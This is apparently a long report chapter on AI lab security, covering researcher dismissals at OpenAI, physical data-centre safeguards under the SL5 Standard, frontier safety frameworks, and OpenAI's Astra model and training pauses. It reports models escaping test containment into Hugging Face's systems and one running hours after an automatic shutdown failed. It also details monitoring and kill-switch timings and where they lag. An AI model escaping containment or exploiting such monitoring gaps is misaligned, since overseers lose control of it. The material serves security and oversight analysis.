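### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Rules about confidential information can also affect people who say they are trying to make a company safer. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. *The Wall Street Journal* named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to *The Straits Times*' "OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info", all three had recently posted about the dangers of AI, and the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

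Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate a security incident involving its AI agents, and Korbak was the technical contact. He says talking to METR was his job. The three researchers said in an open letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged others from speaking openly.

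OpenAI denies this. In a statement of 9 October, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that the investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It added that it forgives good-faith mistakes and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It did not say what the researchers had shared.

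Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the information was and whether the researchers were allowed to send it. Both sides may be sincere. Someone can break a confidentiality rule for good reasons, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics.

A company can make this kind of dispute less likely by writing down what staff may share with an outside evaluator and naming someone who can approve other disclosures within a day or so. If the rules are vague, cautious employees will tell the evaluator too little, and others will have to guess what might get them fired. Before dismissing someone who has criticised its safety practices, a company could ask someone outside the employee's management chain to examine the evidence and compare the penalty with those in earlier cases.

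Monitoring needs a similar limit. Managers should not be able to search theft-detection logs to find out which employees have contacted a regulator or a board member.

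## Incidents and facility studies: choosing physical safeguards

Air attacks damaged data centres in four countries in 2026, providing some direct evidence of what puts such a site out of action. The evidence on theft is weaker, and advice on keeping thieves out of a building is mostly engineering judgement, much of it taken from American rules for rooms that hold classified material.

### What physical access gives an attacker

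An intruder in an office can overhear plans, photograph screens and use an unlocked computer. Some offices have also held model weights. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that AI developers still sometimes kept them on researchers' laptops.

In a data centre, an intruder can connect a device to the internal network, tap the cables between chips, steal a storage drive or cut the power. Disk encryption gives limited protection once the model is running. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that vendors of confidential computing do not claim it can withstand physical attacks on the hardware.

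Someone who can tamper with a chip shipment doesn't need to enter the building. A backdoor added during manufacture could bypass every other protection on the chip. Nevo wants the US government to map shipping routes and handling procedures to find the points where tampering could happen.

### Delay, detection and response

Walls and locks only slow an intruder down. They work if, after the first alarm, the intruder still needs more time to finish than the guards need to arrive.

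Moving an alarm sensor outwards can give guards time to stop an intruder without any change to the locks. Suppose, using invented figures, that an intruder needs two minutes to cross the fence, four to get into the building, six to open the data hall and eight to remove drives from a rack, and that guards arrive ten minutes after an alarm. If the only sensor is inside the data hall, the intruder needs eight more minutes after the alarm and leaves two minutes before the guards arrive. If a sensor goes off once the intruder has crossed the fence, 18 minutes of work remain and the guards arrive with eight minutes to spare.

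The SL5 Standard adopts US intelligence agencies' response times of five minutes where protected material is left out and 15 minutes where staff lock it in approved containers before leaving. A working data hall is probably closer to the first case, because the machines hold the weights day and night. Few police forces could promise to arrive in five minutes, so the company would need its own guards on site.

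An insider with a valid badge sets off no alarm. Against insiders, detection depends on a second person being there.

### Safeguards from the fence to the server

**Site choice.** A remote site is easier to fence and watch, but Thiergart doubts that leading engineers would agree to move to the desert. The SL5 Standard therefore allows offices in other cities to connect to the protected network if they meet the same construction rules as the data centre. A company that wants its San Francisco researchers to have this access has to build a secure facility there too.

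**Entry control.** RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends badges, biometric checks, guards and cameras, with entry records kept for 90 days. The SL5 Standard adds a vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors, at every entrance to a protected zone. Sensors check that only one person is inside, to stop an intruder from following an employee in. A face check at the door would have prevented an intern from scanning Linwei Ding's badge for him. Ninety days may be too short a time to keep records, though. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's copying, and by then a company that kept door records for only 90 days would have deleted most of the relevant ones.

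**Escorted maintenance.** Under the SL5 Standard, only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter a protected zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times, so one bribed technician could not let a visitor in at night. The rule is expensive in a building where hardware often fails. If a site needs 20 one-hour repairs a day and each occupies two cleared employees, escorts take 40 staff hours a day, the work of five full-time people. The company could reduce those hours by leaving failed chips in place and replacing them in batches.

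**Tamper detection.** Sensors in the hardware can detect someone opening it and erase the sensitive data inside. Thiergart and colleagues want this protection to cover the parts of the chip that do the computing, because the weights are unencrypted there. The specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth among the most important AI security projects, which suggests they did not think existing hardware was good enough. For old equipment, RAND's baseline includes tracking it from the rack until its destruction.

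**Hardware supply-chain checks.** Before accepting a delivery, the company tests a sample of chips to confirm that they keep other components out of their memory and reject unsigned software. Inspectors can also X-ray parts and compare their materials and electrical behaviour with the maker's specifications. Sampling is good at finding a feature that fails on every chip, but it is likely to miss tampering that affects only a few. If someone has tampered with ten chips in a delivery of 10,000 and the company tests 100 at random, it has about a 10% chance of testing any of the ten. Sealed packaging and a record of everyone who handled the shipment are more useful against this kind of tampering.

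**Signal leakage.** Working electronics give off radio waves and cause small changes in the power supply, and a skilled attacker may be able to extract information from both. The SL5 Standard calls for shielded rooms, filtered power and no wireless devices. It also puts the machines that run the most sensitive models inside shielded racks, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, over a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether AI data centres need all of this, and they list how much shielding the racks need among their open questions.

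Most companies don't need this whole list. For a start-up worried about burglars, RAND's baseline is enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* argues that physical attacks and attacks on power and cooling controls become more relevant once the likely attacker is a sophisticated state.

### Sweeps for hidden devices

Anthropic announced in March 2025 that it would start sweeping its offices for hidden surveillance devices. NBC Los Angeles reported that the company planned to use "advanced detection equipment and techniques". The announcement does not show how often Anthropic searches or whether it has found anything. A sweep at OpenAI is better evidence that sweeps can work, because it found the conference-room recorder about two days after the device was allegedly installed.

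More frequent sweeps find planted devices sooner. A device planted on a random day stays in place for about 15 days on average if sweeps are monthly, and three or four days if they are weekly. The dates should be unpredictable, because an employee who knows them can remove the device the night before. A company can't search every room every week, so it makes sense to start with the few where executives and senior researchers discuss unreleased work, and to hold those conversations only there.

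The SL5 Standard avoids part of the problem by banning cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment from protected zones. A hidden recorder is easier to notice in a room that should contain no such equipment. The ban also keeps people inside from joining video calls, which would seriously inconvenience a research team spread over several cities.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that began work in March 2025 and is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation. It aims for AI companies to be able to reach SL5, the protection level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, by 2028 or 2029. It asks companies to prepare in advance so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, not to operate at that level now. An Institute for Security and Technology page, *The Security Level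 5 Taskforce*, gives a more ambitious target of three to six months.

The SL5 Task Force published a preliminary draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The web edition, updated in June, has 43 controls in 10 families, adapted from the same NIST catalogue that RAND used for its SL3 controls. These controls are only part of what SL5 would require, because this version concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce.

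The Task Force started there because a company can't buy these safeguards quickly. It can change a password rule in a day, but shielding has to go into the walls. Chip makers have to design security features before they send a chip to the factory, so a customer who asks for them afterwards has to wait for a later generation. Staff who will escort visitors have to be vetted and cleared before the building opens.

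The draft lists security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic among its contributors, but says that being named does not imply endorsement of all of it. So far the draft is a design based on expert opinion, and nobody has publicly tested a complete facility built to it. MATS's researcher recruitment page *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* describes a plan to build a prototype data centre with frontier developers in 2026 and test its physical security.

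### What to put in a building contract now

A company that signs a building contract in December 2026 has little time to spare if it wants SL5 by the end of 2028. The closest precedent is the SCIF, the secure room in which American agencies and contractors handle sensitive intelligence. According to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months, and new requirements could double that to 24 to 36 months. If it takes 24 months, the company has to start immediately. Soundproof doors and power filters alone can take up to a year to arrive, according to Bryan Construction's *The Importance of Aerospace & Defense, and the Role SCIFs Play*.

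Bryan Construction builds such facilities, so it benefits from early orders. Both estimates are for government work, whereas the SL5 Standard would let a company's own security chief certify its building. That would avoid the wait for government certification, but Thiergart and colleagues are themselves unsure whether self-certification would give meaningful assurance.

The underlying American rules are changing as well. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes an overhaul that puts more emphasis on radio shielding. The government has since stopped requiring contractors to file a formal plan for coming into compliance, but Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* stresses that they still need to upgrade. A building contract should therefore specify which edition of the rules the builder must follow and who pays if the rules change.

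The US has no finished official standard for the physical security of AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, covers the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, building, power and cooling to a separate initiative. A NIST workshop in July 2026 included talks on the SL5 Standard and on a government framework for AI data centres (NIST, 2026). The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) describes its 12 general principles as a foundation for more detailed guidance.

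Even the SL5 draft leaves open whether the machines holding the weights need their own rack, room or building, and how far protected zones can share power and cooling. Without a final specification to copy into a contract, a company can still pay for the features that would be hardest to add later. These include a single windowless hall with continuous walls, floor and ceiling; space for vestibules; separate power and cooling; and protected conduits between buildings.

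### Building security in or adding it later

Secure rooms cost much more than normal construction, according to Dahms and Cartagena, who write for military engineers. They describe officials deciding on each enhancement by weighing the threat and the cost, instead of installing them all. No public source compares the cost of building SL5 protection into an AI data centre with the cost of adding it later, so the following figures are invented.

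Building in the protection from the start costs $200 million. Adding it later costs $500 million and closes the site for four months, which costs $100 million a month and brings the total to $900 million. The company could also spend $40 million now on a suitable hall, power supply and conduits, then finish the work later for another $300 million without closing the site.

| Chance that the company will need the protection | Build it in now | Prepare now, finish if needed | Wait |
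|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million | $55 million | $45 million |
| 25% | $200 million | $115 million | $225 million |
| 75% | $200 million | $265 million | $675 million |

With these figures, preparing has the lowest expected cost if the chance is between about 7% and 53%. Many growing developers would probably place themselves in that range. The table leaves out the risk of theft during the work, which makes both preparing and waiting less attractive.

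Researchers disagree about whether adding safeguards to an ordinary data centre can ever be enough. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, conclude that a general-purpose design with added controls "has limited upside". They prefer a special-purpose building with fixed software, no networking and very few people inside. RAND's design for running finished models is similar, and RAND says companies could build it today with proven technology. A site with fixed software may suit emergency services or national security work, but researchers who change their code every day could hardly use it.

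The SL5 Standard is meant to keep that research possible. It puts the weights in a small, strictly controlled area and lets staff run experiments in a larger protected network around it. This is more useful to a frontier developer but gives the company more to defend. Nevo argues that nobody yet has a facility, or even a plan for one, that can both make full use of frontier AI and protect it from the most capable states. He recommends studying whether existing buildings can be upgraded and starting with small pilots. He thinks a full-scale site would need tens of billions of dollars and government support.

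### Attacks on data centres and their power in 2026

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near an AWS site in Bahrain. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) reports that fire-suppression water caused further damage. The outages affected banking and payments, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

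AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions. It also warned of a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Months later, AWS said it had not been able to restore access to the data and systems at two of the three sites, according to América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*. Customers without a copy elsewhere may have lost that data permanently.

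On 23 September, a Russian attack damaged a data centre in Kyiv and disrupted internet access for around 100,000 households. TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026) reports that the attack killed four people. Two days later, the Ukrainian government decided to strengthen protection of data centres, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026).

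Ukraine then struck five Russian sites between 8 and 18 October. Three belonged to the technology company Yandex, and one of these housed two of its three supercomputers. The attacks disrupted taxi and shopping apps and Yandex's AI assistant. According to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026), Yandex moved work to its other data centres and restored most of its important cloud services within days, but experts thought full recovery could take months or years. Much of the equipment must be imported, which sanctions make difficult.

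The full damage in Russia is unknown. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, which retells a Politico report, quotes a researcher who inferred that the damage was considerable because two sites were still down. Sberbank, the bank whose site Ukraine hit on 14 October, said its services were unaffected. Some early claims were too strong. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* cites evidence that Russian bot traffic had moved to other hosts instead of collapsing.

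Attackers have targeted power supplies in peacetime. On 3 January, arsonists burned cables in Berlin and cut off about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses, some for more than four days. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* (2026) reports that the group claiming responsibility gave AI's energy demands as one of its reasons. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation. In Arizona, prosecutors accuse a man of planting a bomb at an electrical substation that serves a nearby data centre. The bomb injured him, according to the Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026). A data centre's fence doesn't protect the power company's substation, so the developer needs backup generators or a second supply line from a different direction.

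Companies need to protect their staff as well as their buildings. Nevo recommends clear procedures for threatened employees to contact the government, and thinks people who could single-handedly undermine a system's security may eventually need special protection. A company operating near a conflict also has to decide in advance when it will evacuate a site and who can run it remotely. The SL5 Standard makes remote operation difficult, because it requires anyone controlling the protected network to be inside another protected facility.

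### One site or several

Safeguards against theft offer little protection from drone attacks. The SL5 Standard's construction rules are meant to prevent unauthorized entry, eavesdropping and signal leaks, and radio shielding won't stop explosives. A second site is the best protection against losing a building, but each additional site that holds the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from.

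Suppose, using invented figures, that each site has a 2% chance a year of a local disaster that disables it and a 1% chance of a theft. These events are all independent of one another, and any single site can keep the service running. Suppose also a 1% chance of a military campaign that disables every site in the region.

| Sites in the region | Chance of losing all, local disasters only | Chance of losing all, including a campaign | Chance of a theft from at least one |
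|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.04% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 1% | 3% |

A second site is valuable, but a third adds almost nothing to continuity once a campaign of attacks is possible, and it increases the chance of theft by half. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres before a Ukrainian campaign hit three in four days. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in and around Moscow, within range of the same drones. Much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure, by contrast, runs on AWS, which can move services to other countries.

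A backup site should be far enough from the main site that the same attacker can't reach both, and preferably on a different power grid. It doesn't have to run the most sensitive model every day. The company can store an encrypted copy of the weights there, keep the key somewhere else, and use the chips for less sensitive work until it needs the backup. A thief who stole the copy couldn't use it without the key. After an attack on the main site, the service would stop for a few hours or days while staff brought the copy into use, which most developers could tolerate better than a theft.

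Training one model across several sites is harder to reconcile with strong security. The SL5 Standard keeps each protected area for weights inside one building and bans direct network connections between these areas, so staff have to carry any large transfer on encrypted drives. Drives are quick enough for an occasional backup, but chips that train one model together exchange data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the rule may make such training infeasible, and are asking for evidence on whether any long-distance connection could be secure enough. Until this is settled, a developer that plans to train one model across several cities should check whether SL5 would prevent this before buying land.

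## Company records: security in decisions to train, release and distribute models

A company that finishes a model before deciding how strongly to guard it may have to leave the model unused while it improves its security. Frontier developers try to decide this beforehand in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that link dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks. Eleven of the companies promised to secure their model weights, nine stated conditions for holding back a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

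### From a test result to a security requirement

A framework describes a capability that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The company tests its models for that capability, and a model that has it must get a stated level of protection before it moves to its next stage. This requirement can hold up a release, and in some cases it applies long before a model is released.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyber security, and the ability to speed up AI research. The cyber security thresholds are roughly as follows.

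| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards and security controls |

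OpenAI's security controls apply earlier than its safeguards against misuse because a model can be stolen before it launches. For a model that reaches the High level by speeding up AI research, security controls are the only requirement. OpenAI wants to make significant progress on these controls before any model reaches the Critical level.

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a security standard for High capability but not for Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to write the standard while the model is on hold, which puts pressure on whoever is writing it.

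In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to laws in California and the European Union. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers disasters that cause thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But the newer framework mostly applies to models that OpenAI has already released to outsiders, so it offers less protection during training.

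The newer document also lists safeguards for weights, including encryption, approval by more than one person, detailed logs, inspections of hosting sites, and screening of staff and contractors. It does not name the class of attacker these measures should stop, so an investor could not tell from the list whether OpenAI was aiming for RAND's SL2 or SL4.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as METR quoted it in December 2025, pairs each "Capability Threshold" with "Required Safeguards". One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher one is the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. NBC DFW reported in 2025 that a model reaching the higher threshold would need new security protections before Anthropic released it.

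Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In a version from February 2025, the company matched them to RAND's scale, recommending SL2 for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. This makes its security targets easier to compare with an attacker's abilities.

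None of the three companies can tell from a test score alone whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's tests are better at showing that a model is below a threshold than at proving that it has crossed one, so the company makes an overall judgement based on both the tests and expert opinion. It has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it couldn't rule this out. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the framework's strictness depend on how readily the company admits doubt.

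Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened this language in February 2026. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised not to do so lightly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. One such release could still lead every company with a similar clause to lower its standards.

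### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

Anthropic ranks its safeguards by AI Safety Level, or ASL. On 22 May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. It applied these stricter protections as a precaution because its tests, unlike those of earlier models, could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help amateurs to make weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do so. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model launched the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

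ASL-3 had a deployment standard, which blocked help with these weapons, and a security standard, which protected the weights. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. Two people had to approve access to the weights, staff computers could run only approved programs, and Anthropic capped outgoing data.

Anthropic's security standard was meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, a range of attackers close to RAND's OC3 category. It was not meant to stop states that targeted Anthropic specifically, or the few private groups with comparable resources.

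On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic amended its policy to also exclude employees whom a state had recruited or coerced, and "sophisticated insiders". It defined sophisticated insiders as people who had continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who could repeatedly request that access.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security standard just before having to meet it. Outsiders did not know how many employees had this kind of access, but he argued that the exclusion was large if most of the technical staff did. He also doubted that Anthropic could stop criminal gangs if it could not stop these employees, since gangs often break into an employee's account and use its access.

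Anthropic called the change minor. It argued that theft adds little to the risk of amateurs using the model to make weapons, which is the danger behind this threshold. Greenblatt replied that people might steal the model for other reasons and that it could then spread to amateurs.

Whether the change was minor depends largely on how many people the exclusion covered. If it was ten engineers under close supervision, Anthropic had a fair case. But even a small group with access to the weights may account for much of the expected loss. Greenblatt's complaint about timing is strong whatever the number, because a company that redefines its target a week before announcing that the target has been met gives outsiders little reason to trust the announcement. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were still insufficient against sophisticated insiders.

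### Astra, from test to release

OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest public example of a test result changing a company's plans. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that, after internal tests, it "cannot rule out" that the unfinished model had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company promised more testing, slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

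The new requirements mostly concerned the machines that ran Astra. OpenAI had to isolate any work in which the model wrote and executed code, arrange its networks so that compromising one part would not give access to the rest, and monitor Astra whenever it used tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some Astra training and testing met the new standard eleven days later, but a significant number of jobs were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety research to the secure systems first.

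This was less than the complete halt that a reader of the *Preparedness Framework* might expect. OpenAI could fairly answer that, under the framework, a halt lasts only until the company has specified a standard, and that it had now done so. But OpenAI had chosen the standard itself, and had done so in a hurry for a model it wanted to sell.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI's first model to do so. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*, the company judged its safeguards sufficient for release and planned to limit access to the model's cyber capabilities.

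Twenty-five days had passed since the first warning, far less than the six to 12 months that RAND allows for introducing its SL3 controls. However, OpenAI may have started some of the work earlier, and the safeguards it needed were not the same as RAND's. In December, security assessments reportedly still placed OpenAI at or just below SL3. If so, OpenAI was using defences designed to stop criminals to protect a model that foreign intelligence services would very much like to have.

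Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, which is some evidence that those criteria could hold back a release. The company disclosed the decision on 18 November, the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July 2026, when models in an internal security test escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research machines wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume.

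OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while staff used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had not previously paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

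The new monitoring system continued to cost money after the pause. Simple detectors check every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, although the proportion varies widely between jobs.

That is not 20% of all the company's computing. Suppose a developer uses 40% of its chips for work that it monitors in this way. Monitoring then adds 8% to its total demand for computing. If the developer can't get more chips, a year's research takes about four weeks longer. (The 40% is invented.)

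Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive who oversees product development, took charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems. He reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August, according to one unnamed person cited by The Indian Express. OpenAI has not published the number of engineers, which products they left or how long the reassignment will last.

OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI also abandoned the training run that had produced the model and planned to start again with better alignment training, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). At least part of any computing already used for that run was therefore wasted.

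The incident exposed a weakness in the new safeguards that a test of the alarm alone would have missed. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an eleven-day pause. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to attack its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. It now trains its frontier models with a saved copy of the web instead of the live internet. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), the company also said it has reserved substantial computing power for more of these attacks.

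OpenAI later described a central system that can stop any model running on its research machines. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the model's output ends within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene, and models also stop if the system itself fails. Under its August rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after detection even if everyone followed the rules.

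OpenAI also moved one of its gates to an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those that airlines and nuclear plants use. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI.

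### What the delays were for

Most of this work was meant to protect other people from OpenAI's models. Some of it should also hinder a human intruder, since OpenAI reduced standing access rights, removed vulnerable shared services and improved its security logs. Control Room, by contrast, stops models that are running and would do nothing about an employee who copied a file of weights.

OpenAI gave several reasons for the August pause. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described them as part of a general tightening of standards as models improve. The finding about Astra came in the same weeks, and OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. People outside the company cannot tell how much of the 14-day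 pause would have happened for security reasons alone.

Anthropic also had mixed reasons for delaying training. It postponed training its next Claude model until January 2027 and assigned more than 100 employees to safety work, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic отложила обучение новой модели Claude до января 2027 года* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also disclosed that the company had found more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious, because a large company that searches with AI will find thousands of trivial ones. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks and reports Anthropic's statement that the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

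### How the form of release changes what needs guarding

How a company sells a model affects who can get near its weights. OpenAI recognizes this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which it considers a model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safety measures.

| Form of release | Who can get near the weights | What the developer has to guard | What it can do after a problem |
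|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run service | Its own staff and those of its data centres | Servers, staff access, outgoing data, the customer interface | Close accounts, change or withdraw the model |
| Partner cloud | The cloud company's staff as well | Encryption keys, the approved software, the partner's access | Withdraw the model with the partner's help |
| Customer's premises | The customer's staff and visitors | The hardware, the keys, the choice of customer | Refuse new keys and updates |
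| Limited access for selected users | The same people as for the service that hosts it | Users' identities and accounts, in addition to the weights | Close accounts or narrow the group |
| Published weights | Anyone | Proof that a copy is genuine, and everything still unpublished | Almost nothing |

**A company-run service** gives the developer the most control, but the developer still needs to protect the interface against customers who try to reconstruct the model from its answers.

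Running a model on **a partner's cloud** makes its security depend on another company's administrators, buildings and suppliers. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon and Google as well as directly, and its ASL-3 standard required it to document how a model would meet the same criteria in a partner's environment. Before signing the contract, the developer should settle who at the partner can read the machines' memory, how soon the partner must report a break-in, and whether the developer's own testers may attack the system. Confidential computing reduces the risk from the cloud's administrators.

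**On a customer's premises**, the likely thief may be the customer or one of its employees, who can take their time opening the machine. Google offers its Gemini models for use on customers' premises and relies on confidential computing to protect them. This protects reasonably well against a curious administrator but poorly against someone who can take the hardware apart in a laboratory. The developer may also be unable to see the logs, especially if the customer wanted its own machines to keep outsiders away from its data.

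Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that losing the weights of a developer's newest model would cost it $10 billion. Each partner site that holds the weights adds a 1% chance of theft a year, and each customer's building adds 3%. The expected loss is then about $100 million a year for a partner site and $300 million for a customer's building. Few customers are worth that much. If losing an older model would cost only $200 million, the expected losses fall to $2 million and $6 million. A developer can therefore reasonably install older models in customers' buildings while keeping the newest one on its own servers. This calculation leaves out harm to other people, which would make it harder to justify putting a dangerous model in either place.

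**Limited access** protects a model's capabilities by restricting who can use them. In 2026 OpenAI began releasing some cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. The weights still need as much protection as before, and accounts now need it too, because criminals can buy access to restricted services. The benefit is also temporary. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that other companies soon released models with published weights whose cyber capabilities OpenAI considered only a few months behind the frontier. Restricting access therefore gives defenders a few months to find and repair flaws, which may be very valuable if they use the time.

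**Published weights** cannot be protected, so a framework that requires a company to guard a model's weights closely in effect forbids publishing them. A company that plans to publish a model also has to test it more rigorously first. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained copies to be as dangerous as it could make them, as an attacker might, and concluded that they still did not reach its High capability threshold.

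When several companies handle the same model, each may assume that another is protecting it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, companies that offer AI products, and users to each secure the systems they control. This would give a cloud company a legal reason to protect weights it doesn't own. The developer would still need a contractual right to inspect the cloud company's systems.

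### Can a company afford to slow down?

OpenAI's pauses test Will DePue's claim that AI leaders can't sacrifice speed for security. There is good evidence that OpenAI's managers have sometimes acted as if he were right. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails in which two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to have the models ready on time. The employees say no extra security followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments.

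David Robinson, who helped to draft OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, made a similar complaint in an article for The Atlantic, summarised in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He thinks frontier developers need the slow planning and layers of redundancy found in nuclear plants and airports, and that rules alone won't produce them. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

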